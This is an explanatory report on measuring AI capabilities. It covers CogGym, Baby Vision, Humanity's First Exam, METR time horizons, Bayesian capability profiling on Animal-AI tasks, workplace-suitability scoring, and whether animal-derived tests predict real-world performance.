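CogGym, which Wu and colleagues released in September 2026, contains 258 psychology experiments from 100 papers, mostly on common-sense reasoning about objects, causes and people. The team ran the experiments on 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026, giving the models the same instructions and material as the original participants.

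Many of the questions, such as how much blame somebody deserves, have no correct answer, so Wu and colleagues measured how closely models' average answers followed people's. They used *R*², the squared correlation, which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in step and 0 if they are unrelated. They also compared people with other people to see how high a score could reasonably go.

| | Best model | People compared with people |
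|---|---|---|
| Experiments in text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Experiments with images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Experiments with video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Physical reasoning, the topic closest to the animal tests, was Gemini 3.1 Pro's weakest, with an average *R*² of 0.33 on images and 0.24 on video. But a low *R*² does not show that the model's answers were wrong. Only 11 of the experiments reported accuracy, and on those people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%. The difference was not statistically significant, although a real difference could easily go undetected with so few experiments.

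Wu and colleagues also checked whether poor data explained the gap. They repeated 15 experiments with 521 new participants, whose answers matched the original answers better (0.84) than Gemini's did (0.62).

Newer and larger models matched people better, but progress was much slower than on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding. This comparison is rough, because it sets a correlation against a percentage of correct answers. Among open-weight models of the same size, newer ones were not significantly better on text or images, and on video their correlation with people rose by only 0.026 a year. At that rate, the best model would need about 19 years to reach the human figure for video. This is not a forecast, since developers also make models larger and change the training data.

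*Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) tested basic vision with 388 questions based on textbooks and vision tests for children. In January 2026, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, compared with 94.1% for adults. In a smaller pilot, it scored about 20 points below six-year-olds. Models often lost track of a curve where it crossed another. On questions about which points a line connected, Gemini scored 13.2% and GPT-5.2 scored 31.6%, although Gemini scored much higher overall.

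Ten months later, Kelly and colleagues published results that show much faster progress. Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions in 136 families, with four versions of the same problem in each. In one family, the model has to name the colours of certain letters on a sign. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers calculated two main scores:

- **One try** is the share of all answers that were correct.
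- **Sixteen tries** is the probability of getting a whole family right when the model answers each of its four versions four times.

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on one try, but averaged 86% on sixteen tries. The table compares an older and a newer version of each of two models. All four versions came out after the researchers finished writing the questions in late July 2026.

| | One try | Sixteen tries | Sixteen tries, vision questions |
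|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |

Fable's score on the vision questions doubled in less than four months. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong, which makes those earlier models look worse than they would on ordinary questions. This probably doesn't explain the improvement, because none of the four models in the table was one of those earlier models. But the selection was not fully independent of the models in the exam, because the researchers also used some of those models' answers to check the questions and to decide which version of each to drop.

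Vision is still the main weakness. Perceptual mistakes made up 73% of wrong answers, including 31% in which the model misjudged a position, direction or path and 23% in which it miscounted. Longer reasoning helped little with vision. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned more, its score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical families, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. Longer reasoning had helped GPT-5.4 on spirals, where it could use geometry instead of tracing, but many pictures have no such alternative.

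Kelly and colleagues conclude that the best models seldom lack the ability to answer, because they got at least one of 16 tries right in nearly every family. That is a low standard, and a model could meet it by lucky guessing. GPT-6.2 Astra's results suggest a different explanation for its remaining errors. If it had a 2.2% chance of error on every question, it would get all 16 tries right only about 70% of the time:

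0.978<sup>16</sup> ≈ 0.70

Its actual score was 92.4%, because its errors came mostly from a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. These errors look more like specific weaknesses than random mistakes.

People are not perfectly consistent either. On the questions selected for the exam, individual human answers were 90.8% correct. If people had the same chance of error on every question, they would get all 16 tries right about 21% of the time, compared with about 64% if the errors were confined to the questions that one of the four testers missed. The researchers did not test people repeatedly, so we can't say that the models' 86% is worse than human performance.

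### What a 27-hour task does and does not measure

Forecasters more often rely on time horizons, which the evaluation organisation METR uses to track progress mainly on software tasks. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR measures how long skilled people take to complete each task, then fits a curve to an AI's successes and failures. The 50% time horizon is the human task length at which the curve predicts that the AI will succeed half the time. For a task that takes a person time *t*, the curve has the form

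probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

where *h* is the time horizon and *b* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With an invented horizon of 8 hours and *b* = 1, the AI would complete 80% of 2-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks.

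The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying a task's length by the same factor also does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. An AI can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

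The human times come from professionals who are new to the project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a 2-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in 2 hours, since someone who already knew the code might be much faster. Success on these tasks is also easier to check than in much other work. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

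A model with a long time horizon can still fail at tasks that take people much less time. The questions in Humanity's First Exam took people about a minute, and the best models still repeatedly got some of them wrong. Human time is a useful measure of difficulty within software, where longer tasks usually involve more of the same kinds of work. But knowing how long a program a model can write doesn't help much in predicting whether it can count overlapping keys in a photograph, or vice versa.

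### Inferring what a system can do from what each task demands

A time horizon describes ability on one scale, the length of a task. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden and colleagues introduced measurement layouts, a method that uses several scales at once. They applied it to 68 entries in the Animal-AI competition and 30 artificial agents on the hidden-object battery.

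The researchers first describe how much of each ability each task requires. For example, a task that places the reward behind a long wall and hides it for several seconds requires both steering and memory. They then look for the ability levels that best explain the whole pattern of passes and failures.

Here is a small invented example. Suppose tasks demand steering and memory at levels from 1 to 4, and a system's weaker margin decides whether it succeeds:

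margin = ability − demand

probability of success = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−smallest margin</sup>)

Agent X has a steering ability of 4 and a memory ability of 2. Agent Y has the reverse.

| Steering demand | Memory demand | Agent X succeeds | Agent Y succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 1 | 3 | 27% | 73% |
| 3 | 3 | 27% | 27% |

We can tell X and Y apart by their results on the tasks in the middle rows, but not by their overall scores or the hardest task. Both agents average 50%, and both fail the hardest task, X because of poor memory and Y because of poor steering.

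In practice, researchers have to infer abilities from results. Suppose that an unknown agent passes the first two tasks and fails the last two. The probability of that result is 0.73<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.29, for X and about 0.04 for Y. If X and Y were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the agent is X is now about 88%. In a real analysis, researchers consider every combination of ability levels instead of just two agents, and report how uncertain each estimate is.

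The estimates can then predict performance on a new task. On a task with a steering demand of 1 and a memory demand of 4, X should succeed 12% of the time and Y 50%. These predictions can be wrong if the list of demands is incomplete. In the 2024 Animal-AI tests, language models scored near zero on most of the later levels, partly because they steered so badly. If the researchers left steering off the list, they would mistake poor steering for poor memory.

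### Matching capability profiles to jobs

In August 2026, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues adapted the method to judge which AI systems suit which kinds of work (*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*). They collected about 19,500 questions from existing benchmarks, including 995 from INTUIT, the story-based test of physical and social intuition. Two language models rated how much each question demanded of 18 abilities, on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers dropped two abilities on which the ratings disagreed. They combined the rest into eight groups because demands that always occur together are hard to separate.

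They then estimated ability levels for six systems from Google and OpenAI. On average, object permanence was lowest, at 0.29, and factual knowledge was highest, at 5.59. The estimate for object permanence was also the hardest to separate from the estimates for other abilities. Most of the questions were in text, so the low figure does not mean that the systems failed a version of the cup test. The high figure is an extrapolation, because no question had a demand of 5 in any group and few had a demand of 4.

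For the other half of the comparison, 410 employees chose the five most important activities in their jobs. For each activity, they imagined building a robot helper and divided 100 points among the five abilities it would need most. The researchers used these points as weights *w* and combined them with a system's ability levels *c*:

log(suitability) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*c*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*n*</sub>*c*<sub>*n*</sub>

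Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities. It had the highest average ability, so a company choosing among the six systems could have picked it from that average alone. The profiles changed some of the lower rankings, however. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, moved up the ranking for building rapport because it did comparatively well on language and social understanding.

The formula also lets strengths make up for a weakness that might be fatal in practice. If object permanence has a weight of 5%, lowering a system's level from 4 to 0 takes only 0.2 off its score. A warehouse robot that forgets a person who has stepped behind a shelf is dangerous no matter how good its language is. Employees rarely chose object permanence, probably because people use it without noticing.

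Prunty and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated agents with known abilities and recovered their profiles well. But they simulated and analysed the agents using the same assumptions, so the test shows that the calculation works, not that those assumptions hold for real systems. They describe the suitability scores as a guide to which systems are worth piloting, and say the method still needs checking against what happens in deployment.

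### Whether an animal score has predicted real work

No published study appears to show that animal-derived tests have predictive validity for AI, meaning that their scores predict how well a system performs in robotics or any other deployed work.

In a chapter for the OECD written when GPT-3 was current, Cheke, Halina and Crosby proposed that progress on Animal-AI tasks would indicate which jobs AI could take on. They expected many kinds of jobs to be safe from full automation until AI gained more animal-like common sense. They applied this to office work as well as robots. They wrote that an agent able to use PowerPoint would need object permanence and a kind of intuitive physics for software before it could learn Google Slides without retraining.

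Cheke and colleagues' forecast about software has held up badly. Models now complete programming tasks that take people a day or more, even though nobody has shown that they can pass the upper levels of Animal-AI. Cheke and colleagues might reply that a model that keeps track of files and windows has a form of object permanence. That is possible, but it would mean the arena was a poor way to detect it. Their forecast about physical work is still plausible. They pictured a robot carer looking for a hearing aid that has fallen out of sight, and a robot that forgets hidden objects would do that job badly. But a designer could add a separate program that records where everything was last seen, so a model that fails the test on its own could still work as part of a robot.

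To test predictive validity, researchers could give a range of models an animal-derived battery, put the same models in control of robots, and see whether the battery predicts which ones do well. They would need to allow for general progress, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Suppose that the animal score correlates 0.9 with a model's general ability, robot performance correlates 0.8 with general ability, and the two correlate 0.72 with each other. The last figure looks impressive, but the correlation that remains among models of equal general ability is

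(0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8) / √((1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.8²)) = 0

The animal test would then add nothing to an ordinary benchmark. It would be worth running only if some models scored higher or lower on it than their general ability would predict.

Until somebody does this, a failed test is most useful for predicting performance on tasks that closely resemble it. The general-purpose models that mixed up white cables in photographs would probably mix them up in a server room too, at least if they had to work from similar pictures. Testing them on accounting tasks would be a better way to forecast whether they could run a company's accounts.
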